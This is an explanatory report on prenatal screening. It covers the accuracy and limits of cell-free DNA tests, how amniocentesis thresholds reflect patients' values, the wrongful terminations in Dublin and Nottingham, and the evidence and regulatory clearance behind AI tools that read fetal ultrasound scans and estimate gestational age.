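The three conditions were more common in pregnancies with a no-call result, affecting 2.8% of those 287 pregnancies compared with 0.7% of the pregnancies with a result. The usual cause of a no-call is too little placental DNA, which is more common early in pregnancy and in heavier women. Pregnancies with Edwards' or Patau's syndrome may also have a small placenta that releases less DNA. In SMART, five of the 15 pregnancies with Patau's syndrome had no result from the first sample, compared with three of the 100 with Down's syndrome. Dar and colleagues therefore recommend further investigation after a no-call.

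Leaving out the no-calls also makes a test look better. In SMART, the test detected 123 of the 125 affected pregnancies for which it gave a result, a sensitivity of 98.4% for the three conditions together. It gave no result for another eight affected pregnancies. Counting those as undetected lowers the sensitivity to 123 out of 133, or 92.5%.

Near the end of the study, Natera produced a new version of the software that used a deep neural network. The company trained it on 1.6 million sequenced mixtures of maternal and placental DNA to separate the faint placental signal from the noise in samples with little placental DNA. The laboratory also sequenced high-risk samples more deeply to reduce false positives. When the researchers ran the new version on the SMART samples without access to the outcomes, the no-call rate fell from 3.4% to 1.4% for the first sample, and from 1.6% to 0.5% when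 an optional second sample was included. Sensitivity and specificity stayed about the same among women who got a result, and the number of affected pregnancies detected rose from 123 to 127.

The machine-learning network helped mainly by letting the laboratory report a result more often. It resolved many of the harmless no-calls (tests that give no result), so those that remained were more worrying than before. Two of the 28 pregnancies that still had no result after two samples had Patau's syndrome.

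The tests studied in SMART are now an older generation. In *First‐Trimester Cell‐Free DNA Screening for Common Trisomies Using Rolling‐Circle Amplification* (De Paco Matallana, Sánchez Romero and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary first-trimester screening, 2,689 of 2,729 pregnancies had a test result and about 1.5% did not.

### Newer figures and rarer conditions

Two more recent studies from China show how much the predictive value can vary. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Prenatal Diagnosis and Pregnancy Decisions of 767 Singleton Pregnancies*, followed up positive results among 113,654 pregnancies tested between 2017 and 2022. Zhang, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Analysis of diagnostic consistency rate and pregnancy outcomes in pregnant women*, studied 342 women at one hospital who had amniocentesis after a positive result between 2021 and 2025. The table gives the share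 of positive results that further testing confirmed, with the whole SMART cohort for comparison.

| Study | Down's | Edwards' | Patau's | Small missing or extra segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues | 95.1% | 72.7% | 71.4% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 87.8% | 53.8% | 20.0% | 29.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 68.5% | 42.3% | 15.4% | 29.3% |

Differences in prevalence account for part of this spread. Only 9% of the women in the study by Zhang and colleagues were 35 or older. Among these older women, 82% of positive results for Down's syndrome were correct, compared with 67% among younger women. The laboratories also used different methods and cut-offs.

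*The Implementation and Clinical Validation of a Whole-Genome Sequencing Non-Invasive Prenatal Test* (2026) shows how prevalence affects the share of positive results that are correct. Among 11,235 pregnancies, 91.8% of positives for Down's syndrome and 85.7% for Edwards' syndrome were correct. At the prevalence in the general population, the expected figures for the same test are only about 80% and 56%. For Patau's syndrome, doubling the prevalence from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 raises the expected figure from about 50% to 67%.

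Some laboratories also look for microdeletions, which are missing stretches of chromosome too small to see under an ordinary microscope. The best known is 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, also called DiGeorge syndrome, which can cause heart defects and learning difficulties. *Validation of a SNP-based non-invasive prenatal test* (2018) puts its prevalence at 1 in 1,442 pregnancies. A systematic review, *Validity and Utility of Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing for Copy Number Variations* (2022), gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.74% for such tests. At those rates, out of 100,000 pregnancies, about 62 of the 69 affected ones would test positive, but so would about 260 unaffected ones. About 19% of positive results would therefore be correct, close to the 18% the review reports. Among women whose ultrasound had shown nothing unusual, 4.9% of positive results were correct, though the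 sample was small.

Better laboratory methods can help. In one test described in the review, sequencing positive samples more intensively raised the share of positive results for 22q11.2 deletion that were correct from 15.7% to 44.2%. But the recent figures for small missing or extra chromosome segments in general are still low. The guideline comparison *First-Trimester Ultrasound* (2026) reports that German guidance advises against using cell-free DNA to look for microdeletions.

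Even a confirmed missing or extra segment may not make the child ill. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 151 women had an invasive test after a positive result of this kind, and the test confirmed the result for 44 of them. For 20 of those 44, geneticists could not tell whether the change was harmful. Only 23 of the 151 women, or 15%, had a fetus with a change known to cause disease.

### Where to draw the line

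Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have amniocentesis, and her chance of carrying an affected fetus is p. The procedure causes a miscarriage with probability r. Let B stand for how much detecting the condition would be worth to her, and L for how bad it would be to lose the pregnancy because of the procedure, measured on the same scale. Her expected benefit is p × B and her expected harm is r × L. The test is worth having if the benefit is larger, so:

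p × B > r × L, which means p > r × L/B

She does not have to put a number on each outcome separately, because only the ratio L/B affects the answer. The formula simplifies the decision by assuming that amniocentesis will find the condition if it is there, and by leaving out the cost, the discomfort and the anxious wait for results.

Estimates of r have fallen. According to *New approach for estimating risk of miscarriage after chorionic villus sampling* (2020), the traditional figure of 1% came from the only trial that compared amniocentesis with no procedure. Doctors assumed that chorionic villus sampling carried about the same risk because other trials had found the two procedures similar. Public Health Wales' *Information about antenatal screening tests* now describes the risk as probably below 0.5%, or around 1 in 200.

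Other estimates are lower still. *Foetal loss after chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis in twin pregnancies* (2022) cites a pooled figure of 0.35% for single pregnancies, and Chen and colleagues cite about 0.11% for amniocentesis. A meta-analysis, *Risk of miscarriage following amniocentesis or chorionic villus sampling* (2019), found that the added risk seemed negligible when researchers compared women with the same risk profile. The comparison group matters because women who have these procedures are more likely to be carrying a fetus with a chromosomal condition, and such pregnancies miscarry more often anyway.

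Two hypothetical women, Anna and Beth, value the test differently. Anna conceived after years of fertility treatment and would continue the pregnancy whatever the result. She would like to be prepared, but she thinks losing the pregnancy would be five times as bad as detecting the condition would be good, so her L/B is 5. Beth feels unable to raise a child with a serious disability. To her, detection is worth twice as much as avoiding a miscarriage, so her L/B is 0.5. The table shows how likely an affected fetus must be before the test is worthwhile for each woman.

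| Risk of miscarriage from the procedure | Anna's threshold | Beth's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.35% | 1 in 57 | 1 in 571 |
| 0.11% | 1 in 182 | 1 in 1,818 |

If both women have a calculated chance of 1 in 150, and the procedure carries a risk of 1 in 200, Anna should decline amniocentesis and Beth should accept it, and neither has misunderstood the figures. If the true risk is 0.11% (about 1 in 900), Anna should accept it too, even though her values have not changed. If Beth's chance were 1 in 1,000 and the risk were 0.11%, she would still have good reason to want the test, but the English programme would put her in the lower-chance group.

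Any single cut-off therefore implies a ratio of L to B. If the threshold for an invasive test were 1 in 150 and the procedure's risk of miscarriage were 1 in 200, the cut-off would imply that the harm of a miscarriage is 1.3 times the benefit of detection. If the risk were 0.11%, the same cut-off would imply that the harm is about six times the benefit. New evidence about the procedure's risk can change the values built into a cut-off without anybody deciding to change them. The comparison is rough for England today, because a woman above the cut-off can now choose the cell-free DNA test, which carries no risk of miscarriage.

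Parents reason in roughly this way, though less formally. In the University of Oxford's *Interview AN35*, a parent whose screening result was 1 in 32 recalls worrying about losing a healthy baby through the test. This worry was only a small part of the decision, and the couple went ahead with the test. The parent thought people might "take a view on it" at a risk of 1 in 400. A neural network trained on millions of pregnancies might estimate p and r more precisely, but the woman or the health service would still have to choose L/B.

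The cut-off for the cell-free DNA test is also a judgement, and laboratories have chosen different ones. Natera used a risk of 1 in 100 in the SMART study. Zhang and colleagues counted a result as positive for Down's syndrome if the risk was at least 1 in 270 or the Z-score was at least 3. A Z-score measures how far the amount of DNA from a chromosome is above the expected amount, in standard deviations. *Cell-free DNA screening in clinical practice* (Valderramos, Rao and colleagues, 2016) compared four laboratories' results for patients at a Los Angeles practice. The laboratory with the fewest no-calls had a higher proportion of false positives, which suggests that it was reporting some results that the others would have withheld.

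A cut-off also discards information that the woman could use. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 69% of positives with a Z-score between 3 and 5 were false, compared with none of those with a Z-score above 12. In England, women in both ranges would get the same higher-chance result, even though those in the lower range have far more reason to doubt it.

### Two tests on the same placenta

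A second positive test is strong evidence only if it would not be wrong for the same reason as the first. The "fetal" DNA in a pregnant woman's blood comes from the outer cells of the chorionic villi, the finger-like projections of the placenta (*An overview of current prenatal genetic screening and diagnosis guidelines*, 2025). Chorionic villus sampling takes a piece of the same tissue.

The placenta can differ genetically from the fetus if a cell divides wrongly after the two have begun to separate. If only the placenta has an extra chromosome, the blood test will detect it, and a rapid test on the placental sample may detect it too. Both results would be correct for the placenta but would lead people to believe wrongly that the fetus also has the extra chromosome.

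A second positive test is weaker evidence when both tests can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose 100 women have a positive blood test for Edwards' syndrome, and 50 of them are carrying an affected fetus. Each has a second test that detects every affected fetus and has a false positive rate of 1%. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test will be positive in the 50 affected pregnancies and in about one unaffected one, so around 99% of women with two positive tests will be carrying an affected fetus. But if 20 of the 50 false positives came from abnormal cells in the placenta, and the second test samples those cells too, about 70 women will have two positive tests, and only 50 of them, or 71%, will be carrying an affected fetus.

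To get around the problem, laboratories can grow cells from the placental sample for a week or two and then examine the full set of chromosomes. The cultured cells come mainly from the core of the villi, which is more closely related to the fetus than the outer layer is. Amniocentesis avoids the placenta, but the woman usually has to wait longer for it. The SMART study did not count a mixture of normal and abnormal cells as confirmed if only the placental sample had shown it.

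An ultrasound scan provides a different sort of evidence because it shows the fetus directly. *Patient choice and clinical outcomes following positive noninvasive prenatal screening for aneuploidy* (Dobson, Reiff and colleagues, 2016) covers 114 women with positive blood tests at two academic centres. The positive result was correct in 93.6% of cases where ultrasound had also found something unusual and in 58.6% of cases where it had not. A normal scan is therefore a good reason to wait for the full laboratory result.

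### The Dublin and Nottingham cases

The Irish Times' *Couple wrongly advised of fatal foetal abnormality settle case* describes the case of Rebecca Price and Patrick Kiely, who were expecting their first child. Price had a normal ultrasound scan at 12 weeks, on 21 February 2019. A week later, she learned that her Harmony test, which analyses cell-free DNA, was positive for Edwards' syndrome. A second scan was also normal. Her private clinic in Dublin advised chorionic villus sampling and sent the sample to a laboratory in Glasgow, where a rapid test detected the extra chromosome.

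According to the couple's legal claim, their consultant wrongly told them on 11 March that the baby had a fatal abnormality and the pregnancy was not viable. They said they had made clear that they would consider a termination only if the baby had no chance of survival. Price ended the pregnancy on 14 March.

The full chromosome analysis later showed a normal male result. In their claim, the couple attributed the difference to abnormal cells confined to the placenta, a well-known phenomenon. They also said that nobody had referred them to a genetic counsellor, and that doctors had wrongly assured them afterwards that the full result would not have changed the advice.

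The defendants were the National Maternity Hospital, the Glasgow laboratory and five consultants at the clinic. RTÉ's *Couple settle High Court actions in wrongful termination case* reported that they admitted full liability in June 2021, and the couple settled the next day. Under the settlement, the defendants agreed to tell Ireland's health minister in writing that the DNA most likely came from a chromosomally normal boy, although they could not completely exclude a mixture of cells. The couple called for doctors who suspect a genetic condition to wait for the full analysis whenever the scan is normal.

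A similar case had happened in Nottingham a few weeks earlier. In January 2019, a blood screening test showed a high chance that Carly Wesson and Carl Everson's baby had a chromosomal condition. Wesson had chorionic villus sampling at City Hospital, and two days later the hospital told the couple that the initial result indicated Patau's syndrome. They told the BBC that they had asked whether the more detailed analysis, due in two weeks, might give a different result, and that the consultant had said it would not. Wesson ended the pregnancy at 14 weeks.

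Six weeks later, the couple learned at what they thought was a routine follow-up appointment that the detailed analysis was normal. All 50 cells the laboratory studied had the usual chromosomes. After investigating, the hospital trust described false positives as a well-recognised hazard of early results from this procedure. It blamed a series of failures in "care, knowledge and process", and its chief executive apologised.

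British abortion law generally requires two doctors to agree that there are legal grounds for a termination, so a second doctor should have provided a further check. In the BBC's *Couple believe law was broken in abortion sign-off*, Wesson said that the consultant had offered to end the pregnancy on the day the couple decided, which left no opportunity to consult anyone else. The second signature on the form was undated. The trust replied that nothing indicated the second doctor had lacked the relevant information. Police were examining the case as part of a wider investigation.

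Another couple told the BBC about a termination at the same hospital in 2017. Doctors had suspected a serious inherited condition after the 20-week scan, and the couple waited several weeks for genetic results. The results had still not arrived when the hospital called to say the couple had less than 24 hours to decide, because the pregnancy was one day short of the 24-week legal limit for most abortions. They ended the pregnancy, and a post-mortem found that the baby did not have the condition.

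In the Dublin and Nottingham cases, clinicians acted on provisional laboratory results before the full ones had arrived. No AI was at fault, and no program miscalculated anyone's risk, as one did in a well-known software failure in Sheffield. In Dublin, more accurate software for reading placental DNA would have found the same extra chromosome, since it probably was in the placenta. A rule against ending the pregnancy before the cultured cells had given a result could have saved it. NHS advice now includes such a rule for women whose scan looks normal.

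### Ending a pregnancy without confirmation

Some women end a pregnancy after a positive blood test without a diagnostic test. Dobson and colleagues recorded 56 terminations for a suspected or confirmed trisomy (an extra copy of a chromosome), of which 11, or about 20%, took place without a chromosome analysis. Some of those women may have had other evidence, such as an abnormal scan.

The share was smaller in the larger study by Chen and colleagues. Almost 90% of the women they followed up after a positive result for one of the three main conditions had an invasive test, which insurance covered. Of the 54 who refused, 35 ended the pregnancy. These made up about a tenth of all terminations for the three conditions. If positives were as reliable among the women who refused as among those who had the test, about 11 of the 35 fetuses would have been unaffected. This estimate is rough because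 scans may have given some of the women further reason to believe the result.

Other researchers found that women rarely ended a pregnancy on the basis of the blood test alone. Valderramos and colleagues recorded 64 terminations, three of them without diagnostic confirmation. In two of those three, an ultrasound scan had also found abnormalities; the third woman had a normal scan. Lu, Saller and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Pregnancy Outcomes After Abnormal Cell-Free DNA Test Results*, found that nine of the ten women who ended their pregnancies had had an invasive test or an ultrasound showing major abnormalities. *The clinical utility of DNA-based screening for fetal aneuploidy* (2017), an American study of ordinary obstetric practices, found that all 16 women with positive results saw genetics professionals, and all seven terminations followed a confirmed diagnosis.

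Women's decisions after a positive screening result vary greatly with the suspected condition. At a hospital in Jiangxi, China, all four women who refused a diagnostic test after a positive result for Down's or Edwards' syndrome ended their pregnancies, according to *Performance of expanded non-invasive prenatal testing for fetal aneuploidies* (2023). By contrast, *Outcomes of pregnancies that screened positive for sex chromosome aneuploidy* (2025) reports no terminations among 37 women who had no prenatal diagnostic test after a positive result for an unusual number of X or Y chromosomes, which often has milder effects. Of the 17 babies in that group whose chromosomes were tested after birth, ten had typical sex chromosomes.

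Women with a positive result for a microdeletion or a small extra segment seem cautious as well. In *The performance evaluation of NIPT for fetal chromosome microdeletion/microduplication detection* (2024), 120 such women had no prenatal diagnosis. Seven ended the pregnancy, because of ultrasound findings or for other reasons, and the other 113 had healthy babies.

Zhang and colleagues report that all 200 women with a positive result for Down's syndrome had amniocentesis, that it confirmed the condition in 137 cases, and that 178 of the 200 women ended the pregnancy. If these figures are correct, at least 41 women ended a pregnancy in which amniocentesis had not confirmed Down's syndrome. Some of the fetuses may have had another abnormality. A recording error is also possible, since the paper gives two different totals for positive sex chromosome results, 96 and 103.

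Studies of this kind can also miss cases like those in Dublin and Nottingham. Price and Wesson both had an invasive test before their terminations, so a researcher who counted invasive procedures, as Lu and colleagues did, would have put them among the women who sought confirmation.

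## How accurately AI reads fetal ultrasound scans

The two normal ultrasound scans in the Dublin case were correct, but scans miss many abnormalities. Day, Matthew and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, cite a British audit in which only 50.4% of infants who needed heart surgery had been diagnosed before birth. One reason, according to FrenchWeb's *Dépistage prénatal*, is that the person scanning has to pick out heart structures a few millimetres across in a moving fetus and is usually not a heart specialist.

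### Four tasks for the software

Software for the anomaly scan can recognise which view of the fetus is on the screen, check that the sonographer has captured every required view, measure the fetus, or flag something that looks abnormal. Only the last task requires judging whether the fetus may have a defect, and a program that does the other three well may be no use for detecting defects.

A neural network recognises views by labelling each frame of the video, for example as a "four-chamber view", a slice through the chest that shows all four chambers of the heart. Innolitics' *Sonio Detect*, a summary of US regulatory records, reports a test of one such program on 36,769 images. The program recognised 91.3% of views, and between 86.1% and 96.7% of individual structures, depending on the structure and the stage of pregnancy. These figures don't show whether the program would detect a malformation,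 because even a badly malformed heart can appear in a technically perfect four-chamber view.

To check that a scan is complete, the software mostly has to list the views it has recognised so far. This could save many women a second visit. FrenchWeb reports that 30% to 40% of examinations are later found to be incomplete and the clinic has to call the patient back, but that figure comes from BrightHeart, a French company that sells such software.

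A sonographer normally measures the fetus by freezing the picture and placing markers on it, once or perhaps three times. Venturini, Budd and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans*, describe a program that instead measures every frame showing the right anatomy. It combines the results into one estimate, with a range in which the true value should lie. The program matched human performance on 1,457 recorded scans containing 48 million frames. The researchers then put the method into a tool that sonographers could use during a scan.

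### The King's College London trial

Day and colleagues tested that tool in a randomised trial at a London teaching hospital. They recruited 58 sonographers and 78 pregnant women, 26 of whom were carrying a fetus with a known heart defect. On each study day, two sonographers and up to three of the women came in. A random draw decided which sonographer would use the AI, and each woman had one scan with it and one without. The sonographers did not know which fetuses had a defect, or that the trial was about hearts.

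The AI recognised 13 standard views, saved images of them and took four measurements, while a tablet showed the sonographer what was still missing. It did not diagnose anything, so the sonographer still had to look at the heart and decide whether it was normal.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Heart defects detected | 21 of 26 (80.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) |
| False alarms among normal hearts | 0 of 52 | 4 of 52 |
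| Median scan time | 11.4 minutes | 19.7 minutes |
| Median workload score (higher means harder) | 35.3 | 46.5 |

The scans were much quicker and the sonographers found them easier. An earlier pilot study suggests that most of the time was saved because sonographers no longer had to freeze the screen to save and measure images. King's College London's *AI could help sonographers identify abnormalities in unborn babies more quickly* suggests that sonographers could spend the extra time with the parents, though a busy hospital might book more scans instead.

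Detection hardly changed. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *PROMETHEUS*, predicted that the AI would improve it, but the published analysis tested only whether the AI-assisted scan was "non-inferior", which here meant less than 25 percentage points worse. The scan met that standard. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 18.9 points worse to 26.6 points better, so the AI may have led sonographers to miss many more heart defects or many fewer. Day and colleagues say that the trial could detect only large differences and call for caution, yet they also conclude that the time savings came "without a reduction in diagnostic performance", which the trial was too small to establish.

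The detection rates in the abstract are higher, at 88.9% with AI and 81.5% without, because they include malformations of every kind. During the AI-assisted scans, sonographers wrongly suspected four problems outside the heart, such as a cleft lip or a club foot, and three of the four fetuses also had a heart defect. A scan that missed the heart defect but raised a false suspicion about a foot may therefore have counted as a success.

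The trial differed from ordinary screening in several ways. Specialists had already found all 26 heart defects, so the trial could not show whether the tool helps find defects that screening misses. The fetuses were about 25 weeks old on average, with larger hearts than sonographers see at 20 weeks. Eight of the 26 had a right aortic arch, in which the body's main artery bends to the right instead of the left. This is often harmless on its own. The sonographers knew that some fetuses might have a malformation and scanned at most three women each, so they may have taken more care than they would with a full day's list.

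Experts who did not know how each image had been taken initially rated the AI's images lower than the sonographers'. A newer program, applied afterwards to the same recordings, picked better images for many of the views. The AI's measurements varied less between scans than the manual ones, but its head circumferences differed from the sonographers' by about 5 mm on average. Nobody could tell which were right because there was no independent measurement of the head.

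### Software that flags heart defects

The King's tool left the judgement about the heart to the sonographer. BrightHeart's Fetal EchoScan makes part of that judgement by looking for eight suspicious findings, such as a hole where the heart's chambers meet or one ventricle much larger than the other. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software to Aid in the Identification of Ultrasound* (2025), printed in *Obstetrics & Gynecology* in January 2026, tested whether software of this kind helps doctors.

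The researchers collected 200 recorded examinations from 11 centres, half of them with at least one suspicious finding. Seven obstetrician-gynaecologists and seven specialists in high-risk pregnancy reviewed every examination once with the software and once without.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 78.2% | 93.5% |
| Specificity | 75.9% | 97.0% |
| Area under the curve | 0.825 | 0.974 |
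| Average reading time | 274 seconds | 226 seconds |

The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal examination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A reader who guessed would score 0.5. Readers did much better with the software on this measure and the others.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors did surprisingly badly without the software. They raised a false alarm in 24% of the normal examinations. At that rate in ordinary practice, they would send nearly a quarter of all healthy fetuses to specialist clinics. The sonographers in the King's trial, who scanned real women without the AI, raised false alarms in 7.7%. Half the examinations the doctors read showed an abnormal heart, which probably made them quicker to suspect one.

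The study also included only recordings with three readable views of the heart, and the software can't find a defect in a view that wasn't recorded. Getting those views is a large part of a sonographer's work, and is sometimes impossible because of the fetus's position.

Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, tested a rival product, Sonio Suspect, which checks for eight findings in the head, chest and abdomen. Thirteen American doctors read 750 still images, a third of them abnormal. With the AI, their sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5% and their specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. Their scores started low partly because of the format, since a doctor would normally watch a moving heart from several angles. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the product.

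The doctors also agreed with one another far more often when they used Sonio Suspect. The researchers count this as a benefit, but some of the new agreement consisted of several doctors making the same mistake, because they followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed a finding.

### False alarms in ordinary screening

A test sample in which half the fetuses are abnormal gives a misleading impression of how likely a positive result is to be correct. Bayes' rule, from the previous section, gives an estimate of the effect. FrenchWeb reports that congenital heart defects occur in about 1% of births. The table applies the sensitivity of 93.5% and specificity of 97.0% from the 200-examination study to 100,000 scans. This assumes that doctors using heart software maintain those rates.

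| Share of fetuses affected | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, as in the study | 46,750 | 1,500 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 935 | 2,970 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 2,997 | 3% |

Heart defects affect about 1% of fetuses, so a false positive rate of 3% produces about three false alarms for every correct one. For a defect that affects 1 fetus in 1,000, the same rate would produce about 32. The true ratio for all heart defects is probably somewhat worse, because the 1% includes small holes and mild valve problems that no scan at 20 weeks would show.

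The King's trial recorded no false alarms among 52 normal hearts, but the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends to 6.8%. At that rate, 100,000 scans would produce about 6,700 false alarms.

False alarms also accumulate when a program checks for several things at once. FDA (2026) reports a separate false positive rate for each of the eight findings that the newest version of Sonio Suspect checks for, including 2.6% for abdominal organs on the wrong side of the body and 18.5% for a missing or unbalanced ventricle. If all eight rates held in ordinary screening and the errors were independent, about 56% of healthy fetuses would set off at least one false alarm. Errors on the same fetus probably overlap, so the real share would be lower, but it would still be at least 18.5% because the ventricle check alone would produce that many.

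A false alarm about the heart usually leads to a detailed scan by a specialist, which carries no risk of miscarriage. The woman waits anxiously for the scan, and adding her to the queue makes other women wait longer. These harms are much smaller than missing a defect in a baby who will need surgery within hours of birth, so a fairly high rate of false alarms may be acceptable at this stage. But most of the software's alarms would be false, and a doctor would have to rule those out before anyone could treat an alarm as a diagnosis.

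### Where the right answers come from

Researchers testing a program need to know which fetuses had a defect, and they often have to rely on experts' opinions of the same images. According to a clearance summary from the FDA (2025), three paediatric cardiologists judged each of the 200 examinations used to test Fetal EchoScan, and their majority view served as the correct answer. The company used the same method when it tested the software alone on 877 examinations. In that test, the software detected at least 98.4% of the examinations with a suspicious finding, with a specificity between 95.8% and 97.0%, depending on how the company counted the 1% of examinations that gave no clear answer.

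These figures show that Fetal EchoScan agrees closely with heart specialists. That is valuable because most women have no heart specialist at their anomaly scan. But if at least two of the three cardiologists missed a defect, the heart would count as normal, and software that also missed the defect would be scored as correct. A baby with a suspicious finding may also turn out to be healthy.

The labels for Sonio Suspect are based less directly on the baby's actual condition. Experts judged each still image separately, without seeing the rest of the examination or knowing any later diagnosis. In about a quarter of the images, the fetus had what Morisset and colleagues call a "confirmed diagnosis", but this meant that the ultrasound report listed the diagnosis, which may not have been confirmed after birth.

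Examining the newborn is a better way to check a scan diagnosis, but it is possible only if the pregnancy continues. After a termination, a post-mortem can reveal a mistaken diagnosis, as it did in the 2017 Nottingham case, but without one the diagnosis stays recorded as correct.

Missing post-mortems could make a program look more accurate than it is. Suppose software flags 100 fetuses and is wrong about 20 of them. Half of the correctly flagged pregnancies and half of the wrongly flagged ones end without a post-mortem, and the hospital counts all those cases as correct. It will then discover only 10 of the 20 errors and calculate that 90% of the flags were right, when the true figure is 80%. A later program trained on these records would learn to repeat some of the errors.

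Day and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding every woman who planned a termination. They followed up 73 of the 78 babies after birth, and all 26 heart diagnoses proved correct. But the exclusion made the sample less representative, since parents are more likely to consider ending a pregnancy when a defect is severe. Unless most of these parents agree to a post-mortem, researchers studying prenatal diagnosis have to either leave these pregnancies out or accept that some diagnoses will be uncertain.

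### Other machines and other populations

A neural network may do worse on images that differ from those it was trained on, such as grainier pictures from another manufacturer's scanner. The usual way to check is external validation, which means testing the program on data from hospitals not involved in its development. *Artificial intelligence in prenatal ultrasound*, a systematic review of 20 studies on detecting anomalies, found that 75% of them had not done this. Half reported both sensitivity and specificity above 95%, often after testing on small datasets. Eleven of the 20 studies came from China, and 17 of the programs examined only one organ or region of the body.

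The commercial products have had broader tests. The test images for Sonio Suspect came from 47 sites in five countries and from four manufacturers' machines. Those for Fetal EchoScan came from the United States and France, and its makers reported consistent results across scanner models and mothers' ages, weights and races. The King's trial used only one scanner model, so it gives no evidence about others.

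The Sonio study, though one of the larger ones, had no record of the mother's race for 71% of its 750 images, and only 24 images came from women recorded as Asian. A difference in accuracy between ethnic groups could easily go unnoticed in data like these.

### Estimating the age of the fetus

Dating a pregnancy by ultrasound usually requires a trained sonographer, and many women never see one. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, a protocol for a study in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, expects that between just under half and three quarters of the women screened will not have had a conventional scan. One alternative is the "blind sweep", in which a health worker moves the probe across the abdomen in a fixed pattern without interpreting the picture, and the AI estimates the fetus's age from the video.

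AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* describes a test of this method that Google researchers led by Angelica Willis published in July 2026. They tested it on 385 women between 16 and 36 weeks pregnant, about half in Chicago and half in Nairobi. None of the five operators had used ultrasound before. The two in Chicago got a handout, spoken instructions and a short demonstration, while the three in Nairobi had six hours of practical training.

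The AI's estimates were wrong by 4.2 days on average, compared with 4.5 days for the standard clinical method. This met the researchers' condition that the AI be no more than one day worse. The system rejected 7.9% of the sweeps in Chicago and 1.8% in Nairobi, which suggests that the extra training was worth the time. Before the test, the team had adapted the model using data from another 120 women, all in Chicago, but its average error was only slightly larger in Nairobi (4.3 days) than in Chicago (4.1 days).

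In a 2024 trial reported by Contemporary OB/GYN (2024), 99.8% of gestational age estimates by novices with an AI device were within 14 days, the same share as for experienced sonographers with expensive machines. *Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, found an average error of 2.55 days for blind sweeps and 4.32 days for still images. However, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* notes that only one of those studies came from a low- or middle-income country, where the need is greatest. Lanquist (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, a post on Google's own site, presents the work as a way to get scans to more women who need them.

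Dating a pregnancy is easier to delegate to AI than diagnosis. Every fetus has an age, so every pregnancy in the training data provides a useful example, and dating avoids the false alarms that are common when screening for rare conditions. Researchers can check the estimate against an early scan without waiting for a birth or a post-mortem. Most errors are small, and an error of four days rarely changes a woman's care, whereas a missed heart defect can be fatal. The age of the fetus also does not depend on the parents' values.

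In *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images*, Benson, Walton and colleagues trained a model on more than two million images to estimate gestational age and how uncertain that estimate is, based on the quality of the image. A midwife who sees a wide margin of error can repeat the scan instead of relying on the estimate.

By the earlier definition, a clinic that relies on such a program has completely delegated this step, because the midwife who holds the probe has no independent estimate of the fetus's age. The African protocol lists it as an advantage that the program's estimate "does not require expert review or interpretation".

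An error of a few days matters near a deadline. In the 2017 Nottingham case, a different estimate of the fetus's age would have moved the legal deadline. Dating also affects the combined test's calculation. In *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied AI dating in the weeks when that test is done, checking it against independent measurements by two experienced sonographers. If a hospital adopted a system like this, a dating error could change a woman's calculated chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and she would have no way of noticing.

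### What regulators have cleared

The FDA has cleared software for most of these tasks. The table lists products whose stated uses are public.

| Product | US clearance | What it does | Stated role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonio Detect | April 2024, version 3 in March 2026 | Recognises views and structures, checks image quality | Analyses images that a professional has taken |
| BrightHeart View Classifier | June 2025 | Recognises views | Adjunct to the examination |
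| Fetal EchoScan 1.2 | December 2025 | Flags eight heart findings | Reading aid that does not replace the physician |
| Sonio Suspect, built-in version | June 2026 | Flags eight findings in the head, chest and abdomen | Reading aid, never the sole basis for decisions about care |
| Butterfly's dating tool | March 2026 | Estimates age from 16 to 37 weeks | Helps clinicians decide faster |
| Delivery Date AI | March 2026 | Predicts the date of birth | Adjunct when ordinary dating is unreliable |

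None of these products has clearance to act on a possible defect without a clinician, and all 20 research tools in the systematic review were also assistive. Formally, AI has much less autonomy in prenatal ultrasound than in the skin clinics that discharge patients based on the AI's assessment. Butterfly's tool comes closest to working alone, giving an answer in under two minutes without requiring the user to interpret an image. Reuters' *AI ultrasound pregnancy tool gets US approval* (2026) reports that health workers already use it in Malawi and Uganda.

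American regulation reflects the difference between the tasks. The FDA's clearance letter for BrightHeart View Classifier (2025) classes the software as a tool for managing and processing medical images. Fetal EchoScan and Sonio Suspect flag what may be wrong, so they fall under rules for diagnostic software that sound stricter and were originally written for "lesions suspicious of cancer". Innolitics also lists a December 2025 clearance for BioticsAI, which the FDA classed as part of an ultrasound imaging system.

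FDA clearance is weaker evidence than a clinical trial. For most of these products, the FDA decided that the software was "substantially equivalent" to something already on sale. The makers of Fetal EchoScan and Sonio Suspect did not have to show that more babies with heart defects got treatment in time. The FDA cleared the current Fetal EchoScan largely because the algorithm was the same as in the previous version and only the display had changed. Engineers had rewritten Sonio Suspect in another programming language so that it could run inside other companies' scanners. Sonio repeated its tests on stored images and got similar results, but the scanner's manufacturer is responsible for validating the finished machine.

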